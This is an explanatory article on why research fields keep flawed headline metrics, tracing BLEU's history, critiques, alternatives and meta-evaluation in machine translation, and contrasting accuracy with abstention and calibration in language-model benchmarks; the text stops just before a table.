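# Why research communities keep flawed headline metrics and what makes them switch

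## What a headline metric is and what it decides

A headline metric is the single number that a field or company uses to compare systems and announce progress. In machine translation, that number was BLEU for about two decades. BLEU, introduced in 2002, is based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the headline metric is usually accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly. Both metrics have well-known faults. A good translation can get a low BLEU score because its wording differs from the human translation, and accuracy gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

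A metric is any rule that turns a system's output into a number, and most fields have dozens. The headline metric is the one people quote first, and often the only one they quote.

### How researchers score a translation

An evaluation starts with a test set, a collection of texts in the source language. A human translator translates each text into the target language to produce the reference translation. Kocmi (2022), in *MT Evaluation*, a lecture for translation researchers, gives an example from football. The German source is "2015 verließ Demandt Borussia, wechselte nach Wehen", and the reference is "In 2015, Demandt left Borussia for Wehen." A system produced "In 2015, Demandt left Borussia and moved to Wehen." This translation is also acceptable, but only six of its nine words appear in the reference, so the system loses credit for "and moved to" under a metric that counts shared words.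 Neural metrics, which use a trained language model to score translations, handle such paraphrases better, but their scores are much harder to explain.

The alternative is to have people rate each translation from 0 to 100, mark its errors one by one, or do both. This is slow and expensive, and the ratings are noisy. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators rate the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the ratings of a single translation had a standard deviation of nearly 16 points on average. Cheap human evaluation can also mislead. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that researchers often gave isolated sentences to inexperienced raters, and that such poor practice contributed to false claims that machines had matched human translators. It also found that most automatic metrics agreed better with experts' rankings than the field's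 standard human scores did. Sound human evaluation therefore requires qualified people and enough money to pay them, which makes an automatic score that costs almost nothing to rerun appealing.

Once a year the field pools the expense in a shared task, a public contest in which every team runs its system on the same texts and the organizers score all the results in the same way. The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, hosts it. *The Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (WMT, 2025) dates the first meeting to 2006, when it was still a workshop. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) counts from an event in 2005, where the automatic evaluation already used BLEU. The organizers collect fresh texts each year so that systems are unlikely to have been trained on them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 60 systems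 from the 2025 contest. Participating teams entered 36 of them, and the organizers collected the translations of the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Human judges scored translations in about half of the roughly thirty language pairs.

Those judges also rated the human references, which placed in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to use no human reference in many language pairs and to let translators start from machine output in others.

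### What the score decides

Translation researchers usually need to know which of two systems is better, rather than how good either one is in absolute terms, and they often decide this without human judges. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), a Microsoft study, lists the decisions that depend on this comparison: whether to claim a new state of the art, which model design to pursue, whether to publish, and whether to put a new system into production.

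Microsoft's translation developers used BLEU as their main automatic metric. If a new model raised BLEU, human annotators compared it with its predecessor, and the developers then decided whether to deploy it. If BLEU fell, they dropped the model. Annotators therefore never saw a model that read better than its predecessor but scored worse, and the company had no record of what it had thrown away. This filtering is probably a headline metric's largest effect, and the hardest to observe from outside, because discarded experiments do not appear in papers.

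In 2025 the organizers of WMT itself also used automatic scores to help choose which systems the human judges would see. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the systems that passed had written in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task called for Cyrillic. For 2026, WMT planned to send nearly every system to human judges and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking.

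Companies also use headline metrics to launch products, and they can choose the metric. Tencent's report on its Hy-MT3 translation models uses TransRubric, which the team built itself, as its primary metric. Two language models check each translation for several types of error, and the final score is the average of their marks. The report also gives scores on GEMBA, another metric that uses a language model as judge. Among models that answer without a long reasoning step, Tencent's largest model came first on both metrics, so the main claim does not depend on the team's own metric. Among models that reason first, however, the winner depended on the metric. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of TransRubric's two judges, had the best average on TransRubric, and Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth. On GEMBA, Claude Opus 5.5 was first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was fourth.

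Developers can also optimize for a metric directly, either by generating many candidate translations and outputting the one that scores highest, or by using the metric as the reward during training. Either way, the score tends to rise faster than the quality. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), which released the automatic results in August, warned of a possible bias toward systems that re-rank their own candidates. Kocmi quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the general problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT placed first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. In the human results, released in November, it ranked considerably below the best systems, though it still did better than any other entry in the contest's category for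 small models with downloadable weights.

### How researchers test a metric

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of a metric or of evaluation practice. In translation, researchers usually do this by collecting human judgments and metric scores for the same set of translations and checking how well the two agree. WMT runs a second shared task to compare metrics in this way. Suppose that people and a metric give three systems the following invented scores.

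| System | Average human rating (0–100) | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 34.1 |
| B | 76 | 35.0 |
| C | 71 | 30.2 |

Correlation is one way to measure agreement. It expresses how closely two columns of numbers rise and fall together. Its maximum is 1, and a value near 0 means no linear relation. Here Pearson's correlation, the usual version, is 0.73.

The other common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric ranks in the same order as human judges. For example, systems A, B and C make three pairs. If the metric and the judges both rank A and B above C but order A and B differently, the pairwise accuracy is two out of three, or 67%. Ordering each pair by coin toss would get 50% on average.

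A single very bad system can inflate correlation. Suppose we add a fourth system, D, with a human rating of 20 and a metric score of 8. The correlation rises from 0.73 to 0.99, although the metric still ranks A and B in the wrong order, and that is the comparison a developer would care about. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that such outliers had led researchers to trust metrics more than they should. Adding D also raises pairwise accuracy, to five pairs out of six, but pairwise accuracy still has a plain meaning. It is how often a person who trusts the metric will pick the system that human judges prefer.

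Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft argued for judging metrics by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs for which the metric and the average human rating rank the two systems in the same order. Over 3,344 pairs, twelve metrics scored between 68.8% and 83.4%, with BLEU at 74.6%. Many of the mistakes involved systems of nearly equal quality. On the 1,717 pairs where the human ratings showed a statistically significant difference, BLEU scored 88.2%. WMT used pairwise accuracy to judge metrics from 2021 to 2023, and *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) applied it to a much larger private collection of translations.

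The weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it penalizes a metric as much for swapping two nearly equal systems as for swapping the best and the worst. WMT has since moved to soft pairwise accuracy, which compares both which system the metric and human scores favor and how statistically certain each result is. Lavie and colleagues computed both measures for the 2025 metrics and got very similar values and rankings, though the soft version separated the metrics into 20 distinguishable groups instead of ten.

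A good result on either measure may not last, because a metric's reliability depends partly on whether developers are optimizing their systems for it. Lavie and colleagues repeated their 2025 test without the systems whose developers might have tuned them toward a metric. The soft pairwise accuracy of COMET-22, a popular neural metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's barely changed (0.770 and 0.769), presumably because few developers still optimize for it.

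Meta-evaluation can also show how large a gap between two scores has to be to be meaningful. Kocmi and colleagues at Microsoft note that researchers have traditionally trusted a lead of one or two BLEU points. On the 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues found that a lead of about 3 points is needed for an 80% chance that human judges will also see a significant difference.

### Accuracy, abstention and calibration in language models

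A language model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually with known answers. A grader, which may be a person, a program that looks for an exact match, or another language model, marks each response as right or wrong. Accuracy is the fraction of questions answered correctly. Developers publish accuracy on a handful of benchmarks when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by it.

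A model can also abstain, for instance by answering "I don't know", and a grader who counts only correct answers treats an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions. The first answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The second gets 58 right and 10 wrong and abstains on the remaining 32. The first model has the higher accuracy, 60% to 58%, although it gave four times as many wrong answers. The second would be the better model for many users, but its developer could improve its ranking by having it guess instead of abstain.

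How sensibly a model can abstain depends on its calibration, which is how closely its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. If only 55% are, it is overconfident. Accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Two models may both get 60 of 100 questions right, while one gives most of its wrong answers with low confidence and the other expresses the same high confidence in every answer. A user could filter out most of the first model's mistakes but couldn't spot the second's from its confidence.

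Both communities have known of a fault in their main score. Translation researchers have had over twenty years to act on theirs, as critics were already arguing in 2006 that the field relied too heavily on BLEU. The questions are why researchers kept the score for so long, what persuaded those who gave it up, and whether anything comparable could lead AI labs to adopt a headline score that favors abstaining over guessing when a model is unsure. The translation record consists largely of peer-reviewed academic papers, whereas AI labs publish their scores with commercial releases and don't need a reviewer to approve the number they lead with.

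## 2002 to 2006: BLEU becomes the standard score and its faults are published

Before BLEU, researchers had to ask people to judge which of two translation systems was better. ARPA, the US defense research agency now known as DARPA, ran regular comparisons of the systems it funded. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the evaluators had revised their methods since 1991 as they learned which properties were worth measuring. The 1994 round covered 100 news articles each in French, Spanish and Japanese, and assessors judged the English translations in three ways. For adequacy, they compared each segment with a professional translation and rated how much of the meaning it conveyed. For fluency, they rated how well the segment read as English, regardless of accuracy. For informativeness, they read a translated document and answered questions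 about it.

An evaluation on this scale needed a panel of assessors, which a team could not assemble every time it wanted to know whether a change to its system had helped. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002), a paper by four IBM researchers, proposed paying human translators once for a set of reference translations, then having a program compare any number of machine translations with them in seconds. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy" because the program stands in for the human judges.

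### How BLEU is computed

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, it computes a precision, pₙ, which is the share of n-grams in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. It clips the counts, so an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the output "the the the the" would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference containing "the".

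Precision on its own would favor very short outputs, since a system could translate only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the machine translation, c, and the length of the reference, r. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by this penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

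Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the plan on Tuesday" and the machine translation is "the committee rejected the plan on the Tuesday". The machine translation has eight words, including "the" three times. The reference has "the" only twice, so clipping leaves seven matches and p₁ is 7/8. Two of the translation's seven 2-grams, "on the" and "the Tuesday", are not in the reference, so p₂ is 5/7. Similarly, p₃ is 4/6 and p₄ is 3/5. The product of the four precisions is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.71. The translation is longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 0.71. Many papers multiply the score by 100 and would report 71, which is why researchers talk of BLEU "points".

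The table adds three other possible outputs for the same reference.

| Machine translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee rejected the plan on the Tuesday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| the committee rejected the plan | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| the committee accepted the plan on Tuesday | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.49 |
| the panel voted the plan down on Tuesday | 5/8 | 2/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 1 | 0 |

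The last output is a good translation, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its factors is zero. The output with "accepted" scores 0.49 even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

BLEU works worst on single sentences, and IBM meant it for whole test sets. On a test set, the program adds up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before dividing, so one sentence without a matching 4-gram has little effect on the score. IBM also intended users to supply several references per sentence, written by different translators, so that "panel" or "voted down" might appear in one of them. The program then clips each n-gram at its highest count in any single reference and takes r from the reference closest in length to the machine's output. The extra references help only when a translator happens to choose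 the same words as the machine.

### The evidence that BLEU tracked human judgment

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on English translations of 500 sentences from Chinese news stories. They used it to score three commercial translation programs and two human translators against two reference translations. Twenty people, ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese, rated a sample of the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the judges did. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

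Including the two human translators inflated those correlations, much as an outlier would. Their BLEU scores were 0.19 and 0.26, while the programs scored between 0.05 and 0.09.

Almost immediately, Doddington (2002) ran a larger test of BLEU for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*. It used French, Spanish and Japanese data from 1994 and Chinese data from 2001. BLEU's correlation with human ratings of machine translations was above 0.9 in every comparison except the fluency of translations from Japanese, where the systems were all of similar quality. The scores also varied little with the choice of documents.

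In the same study, BLEU agreed much less well with human ratings of professional translators than with ratings of machines. Doddington suggested that the differences between professionals were too subtle for n-gram counts to capture. If so, BLEU could be expected to become less useful as machine translation improved. The Chinese test was also limited to commercial systems. Nine research systems had taken part in the 2001 evaluation alongside six commercial ones, but assessors had rated only the commercial output. The test therefore could not show how well BLEU agreed with human ratings of research systems, whose development BLEU was about to guide.

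Doddington also found that using two, four or eight references instead of one did not significantly improve correlation, at least for a variant of BLEU on the six Chinese systems. That made it easier to save money by commissioning only one reference.

### Official evaluations adopt the score

IBM presented the idea behind BLEU in July 2001 at a meeting of TIDES, a DARPA program on language technology. DARPA then commissioned NIST to build a scoring tool based on it, before the BLEU paper had appeared at a conference. By the time Doddington wrote, the tool was the "primary evaluation measure" for translation research in the program. Researchers funded by TIDES therefore had a reason to care about the score, whatever they thought of it.

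NIST's (2002) plan for that year's evaluation, published in April, shows how much more convenient automatic scoring was than human rating. Teams would receive Chinese and Arabic news stories by email on June 10 and return their translations by June 14. They would usually get automatic scores within minutes of submitting, but the human ratings of adequacy and fluency would not be ready until a workshop in late July. In a footnote, NIST added that later evaluations might drop human scoring if automatic scoring proved adequate. NIST also let anyone download the scoring tool, and a team with a test set and one reference translation could run it as often as it liked.

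At first NIST preferred its own variant of the BLEU formula. The variant gives more weight to rare n-grams, which carry more information, and replaces the geometric mean with an arithmetic one, so that a shortage of 4-gram matches lowers the overall score less. It also softens the brevity penalty for small differences in length. Doddington reported that the variant was more stable than BLEU and agreed better with adequacy ratings on all four data sets, but agreed better with fluency ratings only on the Chinese set. Despite these results and NIST's early preference, the variant did not displace BLEU. The results of NIST's 2005 evaluation gave each site's score on BLEU-4, IBM's formula with n-grams up to length four (NIST, 2005). In the main Arabic-to-English track, Google led with 0.5131, followed by the Information Sciences Institute with 0.4657 and IBM with 0.4646.

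### Tuning systems to BLEU

BLEU's second role, as a target for tuning, had a deeper effect on the systems themselves. A statistical translation system of the period generated many candidate translations for each sentence and gave each one several partial scores, such as how probable its phrase translations were and how natural the English looked. It then output the candidate with the highest weighted sum of these scores. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed choosing the weights that gave the output the best score on the evaluation metric itself.

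Choosing weights that maximize the metric is hard because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one candidate translation scores 4 for fluency and 2 for faithfulness, and another scores 2 and 5. If the weight on fluency is 1 and the weight on faithfulness is w, their totals are 4 + 2w and 2 + 5w. The first candidate wins when w is below 2/3 and the second wins when it is above, so changing w affects the choice only when it crosses 2/3. Och's method finds all such switching points for a set of sentences with known references, calculates the metric for each interval between them, and picks the best interval. It then varies the weights in another direction and repeats until the score stops rising.

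The method works with any metric that a program can compute, but the obvious choice was the metric by which others would judge the system. This general kind of tuning became "a fundamental part of virtually all modern systems", as Neubig and Watanabe write in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*.

Once a team has tuned its system to BLEU, switching to another metric becomes harder. The system starts at a disadvantage when it is judged by the other metric. If the team retunes to that metric, its BLEU score will probably fall, and its next paper will look like a step backwards to anyone who still compares systems by BLEU. Two later experiments quantified this.

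Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned the same systems to many metrics and scored each version on all of them. Systems did best on the kind of metric they had been tuned to. The Arabic-to-English system scored 46.1 BLEU points when tuned to BLEU and 41.2 when tuned to METEOR, which also accepts matching word stems and synonyms. For Chinese to English, tuning to TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference translation, lowered the BLEU score by three points.

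To check whether the retuned systems translated better despite their lower BLEU scores, Cer and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of outputs for 200 sentences in each language. They mostly found little difference. When one of the pair was tuned to BLEU and the difference was statistically significant, people preferred the BLEU-tuned version. In Arabic, they chose it over a version tuned to one form of METEOR in 62% of comparisons, although METEOR had agreed better than BLEU with human ratings in earlier tests. A metric can be good at ranking finished systems and still be a poor target for tuning. Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and its NIST variant were still the best choice for tuning. One of the alternatives was also impractical because tuning to it took 393 hours, compared with 24 for BLEU.

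A year later, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011), in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, got the opposite result with a different metric and system. Their metric, TESLA-M, matches n-grams as BLEU does, but it also recognizes synonyms and gives less weight to function words such as "the". They tuned one copy of a translation system to each metric and had four judges per language pair compare the outputs for 200 sentences.

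| Into English from | BLEU when tuned to BLEU | BLEU when tuned to TESLA-M | Judges preferred TESLA-M version | Judges preferred BLEU version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.524 | 0.501 | 52.1% | 29.1% |
| Spanish | 0.564 | 0.525 | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| German | 0.496 | 0.456 | 36.9% | 28.1% |

In all three languages, the version that people preferred scored between two and four BLEU points lower. A research group that made this switch and reported only BLEU would have seemed to make its system worse. The results warrant some caution because Liu and colleagues designed TESLA themselves and the German judges agreed only slightly more often than chance, but the French and Spanish margins are large. Nine years after BLEU's publication, Liu and colleagues observed that the field still used it "almost exclusively" for tuning.

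### The case against BLEU in 2006

As early as 2003, Culy and Riehemann warned in *The limits of n-gram translation evaluation metrics* that n-gram scores such as BLEU should be used with great care in formal evaluations, though they thought them valuable for day-to-day development. The fullest criticism came in April 2006, when Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn of the University of Edinburgh argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They complained that conference papers routinely claimed progress based on a BLEU gain without showing a single translated sentence.

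Their argument that a higher score is not sufficient starts from a real output in the 2005 NIST evaluation, a clumsy sentence about guards taking a prisoner to a plane. The sentence has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and its precisions against four references are 15/18, 10/17, 5/16 and 3/15, which give a BLEU score of about 0.42. Splitting the sentence between the two words of every 2-gram that appears in none of the references yields eight blocks: "Appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will", and "to Miami, Florida" with its full stop.

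Every matching n-gram lies inside one of these blocks, because a matching 3-gram or 4-gram is made up of matching 2-grams. The blocks can therefore go in any order without lowering the BLEU score. One reordering begins "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm". In general, a sentence of k words with b matching 2-grams has k − b blocks and so (k − b)! orderings. This sentence has 8 blocks, which gives 8!, or 40,320, orderings. Some sentences by the system with the second-best BLEU score in that evaluation had more than 10⁷³.

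BLEU constrains word choice just as loosely. "When" and "taken" match nothing in the references, so a system could replace them with "black" and "helicopters" without lowering its score. Leaving out a name lowers the score no more than leaving out "the". Callison-Burch and colleagues reasoned that human judges could not find all these variants equally good, so a system's BLEU score could rise without better translations, and might not fall if the translations got worse.

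As the Edinburgh group admitted, this is a theoretical point about artificial sentences. No working system shuffles its phrases at random, and the number of free reorderings shrinks as a translation comes closer to a reference. The argument shows that the formula doesn't guarantee agreement with human judges. Only data can show whether BLEU and the judges disagree about real systems, and the group had two cases.

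In the Arabic-to-English part of the 2005 NIST evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first out of seven came sixth by BLEU. One sentence shows how. In the reference translation, Iran's foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The entry that the judges preferred used "will not attend" and "interfering", and got marks of 4 and 5 out of 5. The entry ranked second by BLEU was garbled and never mentioned a boycott, and it got marks of 2 and 3. Yet the two translations had nearly the same number of n-grams matching the reference.

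Across the seven entries, BLEU explained very little of the variation in human ratings. R², the square of the correlation, was 0.14 for adequacy and 0.002 for fluency. Removing a single entry raised these figures to 0.87 and 0.74.

That entry, from a company called Linear B, was not purely machine translation. Callison-Burch (2005), in *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise*, explains that people who knew no Arabic had helped, either by editing the machine's output or by choosing among possible translations of each phrase. NIST had therefore marked the entry as not directly comparable with the others. The other six were statistical systems of the same type with the same training data, and most of their developers had tuned them to BLEU. BLEU ranked those six rather well, so the case is weak evidence against using it to rank similar systems, but it is better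 evidence that BLEU undervalues good translations produced in other ways.

The second case avoided the problem of human help. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a commercial program that used hand-written rules, with two statistical French-to-English systems they had built. They trained one on all the European Parliament debates available to them, some 14 to 15 million words per language, and the other on only 1/64 of that material, chosen so that its BLEU score would be close to Systran's but slightly higher. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system and found Systran's translations far better than its BLEU score implied.

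Here, too, part of the gap may arise because the test sentences came from the same parliamentary debates as the training data. The statistical systems had learned the phrasing that the references were likely to use, and Systran had not. This is still a problem for anyone choosing a translation program, because BLEU rewarded output that sounded like the reference, which was not what readers cared about.

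### What the critics recommended

Callison-Burch and colleagues considered BLEU suitable for some uses and not others, but did not ask anyone to abandon it. They thought its advantages were "still very strong", since automatic scoring was cheap and made possible some work that could not otherwise be done.

They accepted BLEU for tracking broad, gradual changes to a single system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning, "until a better metric has been proposed". They rejected it for comparing systems built on radically different principles, especially statistical systems with non-statistical ones. They also rejected it for detecting improvements in aspects of translation that BLEU measures badly, or improvements that affect only a few sentences in a test set. For these purposes they suggested a focused human evaluation.

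This was sound advice, but it did not rule out most everyday uses of BLEU. Six of the seven entries in the disputed NIST ranking were statistical systems of one type, and by the critics' own rules BLEU was a fair way to compare them. The rules also allowed a group to tune its system to BLEU and report a gain over last year's version. People who worked on other approaches, such as Systran's, had the most reason to object, but their low scores made them seem the least worth listening to.

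The critics listed earlier projects that had tried to add grammatical structure, or a way of telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, and had failed to raise BLEU scores. They wrote that these ideas might "deserve a second look" with human judges. Nobody could tell from the published scores which ideas were bad and which had improved translations in ways BLEU could not detect.

Official practice changed little that year. NIST (2006) named BLEU the official metric of its 2006 evaluation. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006), presented at a workshop in June, reported on a shared task that scored 14 teams with both BLEU and human ratings of fluency and adequacy. Koehn was still using BLEU two months after co-writing the critique, though alongside human judgments. In a count of 769 translation papers from 2010 to 2020,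 reported by the language-industry news site Slator, 74.3% used BLEU as their only automatic metric.

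## 2007 to 2020: over a hundred alternatives and no loss of ground for BLEU

Translation researchers had many alternatives to BLEU. METEOR was already available when the Edinburgh group published its critique in April 2006, TER followed that August, and over a hundred more metrics had appeared by 2020. Hardly anyone used the newer ones. At the field's main conferences, nearly every translation paper still reported BLEU, and reporting a second metric alongside it became rarer.

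### What the alternatives measured

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, objected that BLEU has no direct measure of recall, the share of the reference's words that the translation covers. METEOR pairs each word of the output with at most one word of the reference. It looks first for identical words, then for words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and then for synonyms. From these pairs it computes precision, P, and recall, R, and combines them with most of the weight on recall:

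F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

A penalty for scattered matches then lowers F by up to half. It equals 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matched words)³, where a chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent in both texts.

Suppose the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience" and a system leaves out "then". All six words of the output match, so P is 1, R is 6/7 and F is 0.87. The matches form two chunks, which makes the penalty about 0.02 and the final score 0.85. BLEU gives the same sentence 0.51, because the missing word breaks up several n-grams and triggers the brevity penalty.

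METEOR's correlation with human ratings was 0.964 and BLEU's was 0.817 on seven Chinese-to-English systems from a 2003 evaluation. Recall alone, which takes a few lines of code, reached 0.941. Seven systems is a small sample, but the field had accepted BLEU on the same kind of evidence. When Lavie and Agarwal (2007) presented an improved version in *Meteor*, they still described BLEU as the "more commonly used" metric.

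TER (Translation Edit Rate) divides the number of edits needed to make the output match the reference by the reference's length, so a lower score is better. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a whole phrase. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) compares the reference "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times" with the output "this week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Moving "this week", replacing two words and inserting "American" makes four edits for 13 reference words, or 31%. The output's BLEU score is 0.32. Both scores are harsh for a fluent and nearly complete sentence.

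Snover and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, in which a person corrects the output with as few changes as possible and the program then counts the edits needed to reach the corrected text. Their annotators took three to seven minutes per sentence. GALE, a DARPA program that came after TIDES, planned to use this version in its 2006 evaluations. Although a funder's choice of metric had helped to establish BLEU, GALE's choice did not replace BLEU in research papers.

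chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, compares sequences of characters instead of words. If the reference has "plans" and the output has "plan", BLEU finds no match, but all three of the output's two-letter sequences (pl, la, an) occur in the reference. This partial credit is most useful in languages whose words take many endings. chrF is also as cheap to run as BLEU and needs no list of synonyms.

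From 2008, WMT's metrics task tested metrics like these against human ratings every year. *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports that ten groups submitted 27 metrics that year, and the test covered 208 translation systems in 18 language pairs. At least five of the metrics had no public version, which made them hard for others to adopt. But the results appeared at the same conference as the translation contest, so researchers who built translation systems almost certainly knew that other metrics existed.

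### What 769 papers reported

The 74.3% figure at the end of the previous section comes from the most thorough count of which metrics researchers used. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) searched the main computational linguistics conferences, such as ACL and EMNLP, for papers with "MT" or "translation" in the title. They kept the 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared the quality of at least two systems, and annotated each one by hand.

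For every paper, they recorded which automatic metrics it used and whether it also included a human evaluation or a test of statistical significance. They noted whether it compared its results with scores copied from earlier papers and, if so, whether all the systems had used the same data. They also checked whether it used SacreBLEU, a standard scoring tool from 2018.

A single qualifying comparison was enough for a "yes", even if the rest of the paper fell short. But a paper that did not mention a significance test counted as not having run one, and a human evaluation of only one type of error, such as pronouns, did not count. The sample leaves out journals, machine learning conferences and WMT itself, where metric specialists publish much of their work.

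| Practice | Period | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported BLEU | 2010–2020 | 98.8% |
| Used BLEU alone, with no other metric and no human evaluation | 2010–2020 | 74.3% |
| Used BLEU alone | 2019–2020 | 82.1% |
| Compared results with scores copied from other papers | 2019–2020 | nearly 40% |
| Compared systems that had used different data | 2019–2020 | 38.5% |

Only about nine of the 769 papers did not use BLEU, and the share that used it hardly changed from year to year. Early in the decade, authors more often reported TER or METEOR alongside BLEU, but by the end most had stopped.

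Over the same period, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics and reported that they agreed with human judgment better than BLEU did. Marie and colleagues found 29 of them at the surveyed conferences and the rest in WMT's metrics task. They left out variants of the same metric and metrics meant only for single segments. Of the 108, 89% never appeared in a translation paper at these conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them. Only chrF and RIBES appeared in more than two papers. RIBES is a 2010 metric for distant language pairs such as Japanese and English.

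In practice, researchers had fewer than 108 alternatives to choose from, because many were one-off experiments and no field could adopt dozens of metrics at once. The neglect of chrF is harder to excuse. It was free, simple and better correlated with human ratings than BLEU, and researchers could have reported it alongside BLEU with almost no extra work.

### The decline of significance testing

Researchers who report only BLEU can at least check whether a gain could be due to the choice of test sentences. The usual method, the paired bootstrap, builds a new test set of the same size by drawing sentences at random from the original, allowing repeats. It scores both systems on the new set and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. If one system wins nearly every time, the difference is statistically significant.

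In 2011, the best year in the survey, 65% of papers ran a test of this kind. The share fell sharply after 2016. Most authors instead judged a gain by its size and called it "small", "large" or even "significant" without a test.

A large difference in BLEU is not necessarily statistically significant, as Marie and colleagues showed with a deliberately absurd experiment. They took one system's translation of the 2020 Japanese-to-English test set, about 1,000 sentences long, and replaced the last sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, a drop several times larger than the gains that most papers announce, but the difference was not significant. Over a third of the significance test's random draws omit the damaged sentence, and the two versions tie in those draws.

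### Two metrics, two winners

A significance test does not help if the metric is misleading. To illustrate this, Marie and colleagues rescored the entries in WMT's 2020 news translation contest with BLEU and chrF. These are the top three entries for Japanese to English, with WMT's human scores added. The human scores allow for each rater's strictness, and 0 is a rater's average mark.

| System | BLEU | chrF | Human score |
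|---|---|---|---|
| NiuTrans | 26.6 | 0.535 | 0.147 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 25.5 | 0.536 | 0.184 |
| OPPO | 24.8 | 0.523 | 0.088 |

NiuTrans led by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant gain that most papers would have presented as an improvement in translation quality. Tohoku-AIP-NTT was slightly but not significantly ahead by chrF, and it also came first in the human ranking.

In *WMT-2020ニュース翻訳タスクに参加して*, a talk by the Tohoku team, 清野, 伊藤 and colleagues (2021) described the human result as a tie for first place, because WMT ranks systems as equal when their ratings do not differ significantly. Before the adjustment for strict raters, NiuTrans had the higher average, 76.4 out of 100 against 75.1. The example is therefore weak evidence that BLEU ranked the worse system higher, but much better evidence that a statistically significant BLEU lead of over a point can correspond to no difference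 that human judges can detect.

The Chinese-to-English results had the opposite problem. The top four systems were within 0.3 BLEU points of one another, and Volctrans shared third place. By chrF, Volctrans was significantly better than the other three, and the human judges also ranked it first, though narrowly.

### Why copied scores were often not comparable

Before 2015, authors rarely compared their systems with BLEU scores copied from other papers. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers did so. Copying a score saves the considerable work of rebuilding a competitor's system, but the comparison is valid only if both teams computed BLEU in the same way.

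BLEU counts matching sequences of words, so the score depends on how the text is split into words, a step called tokenization. Suppose the reference is "a state-of-the-art system" and the output is "a state-of-the-art network". If the hyphenated phrase is one token, two of the output's three tokens match. If the tokenizer splits the phrase at the hyphens and counts each hyphen as a token, eight of nine tokens match, and so do five of the six 4-grams. The same translation then gets a much higher score. Lowercasing has a similar effect, since "The" then matches "the".

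Marie and colleagues measured these effects on two entries from the 2020 contest. For each row of the table, they scored the same translations against the same references, after processing both the same way.

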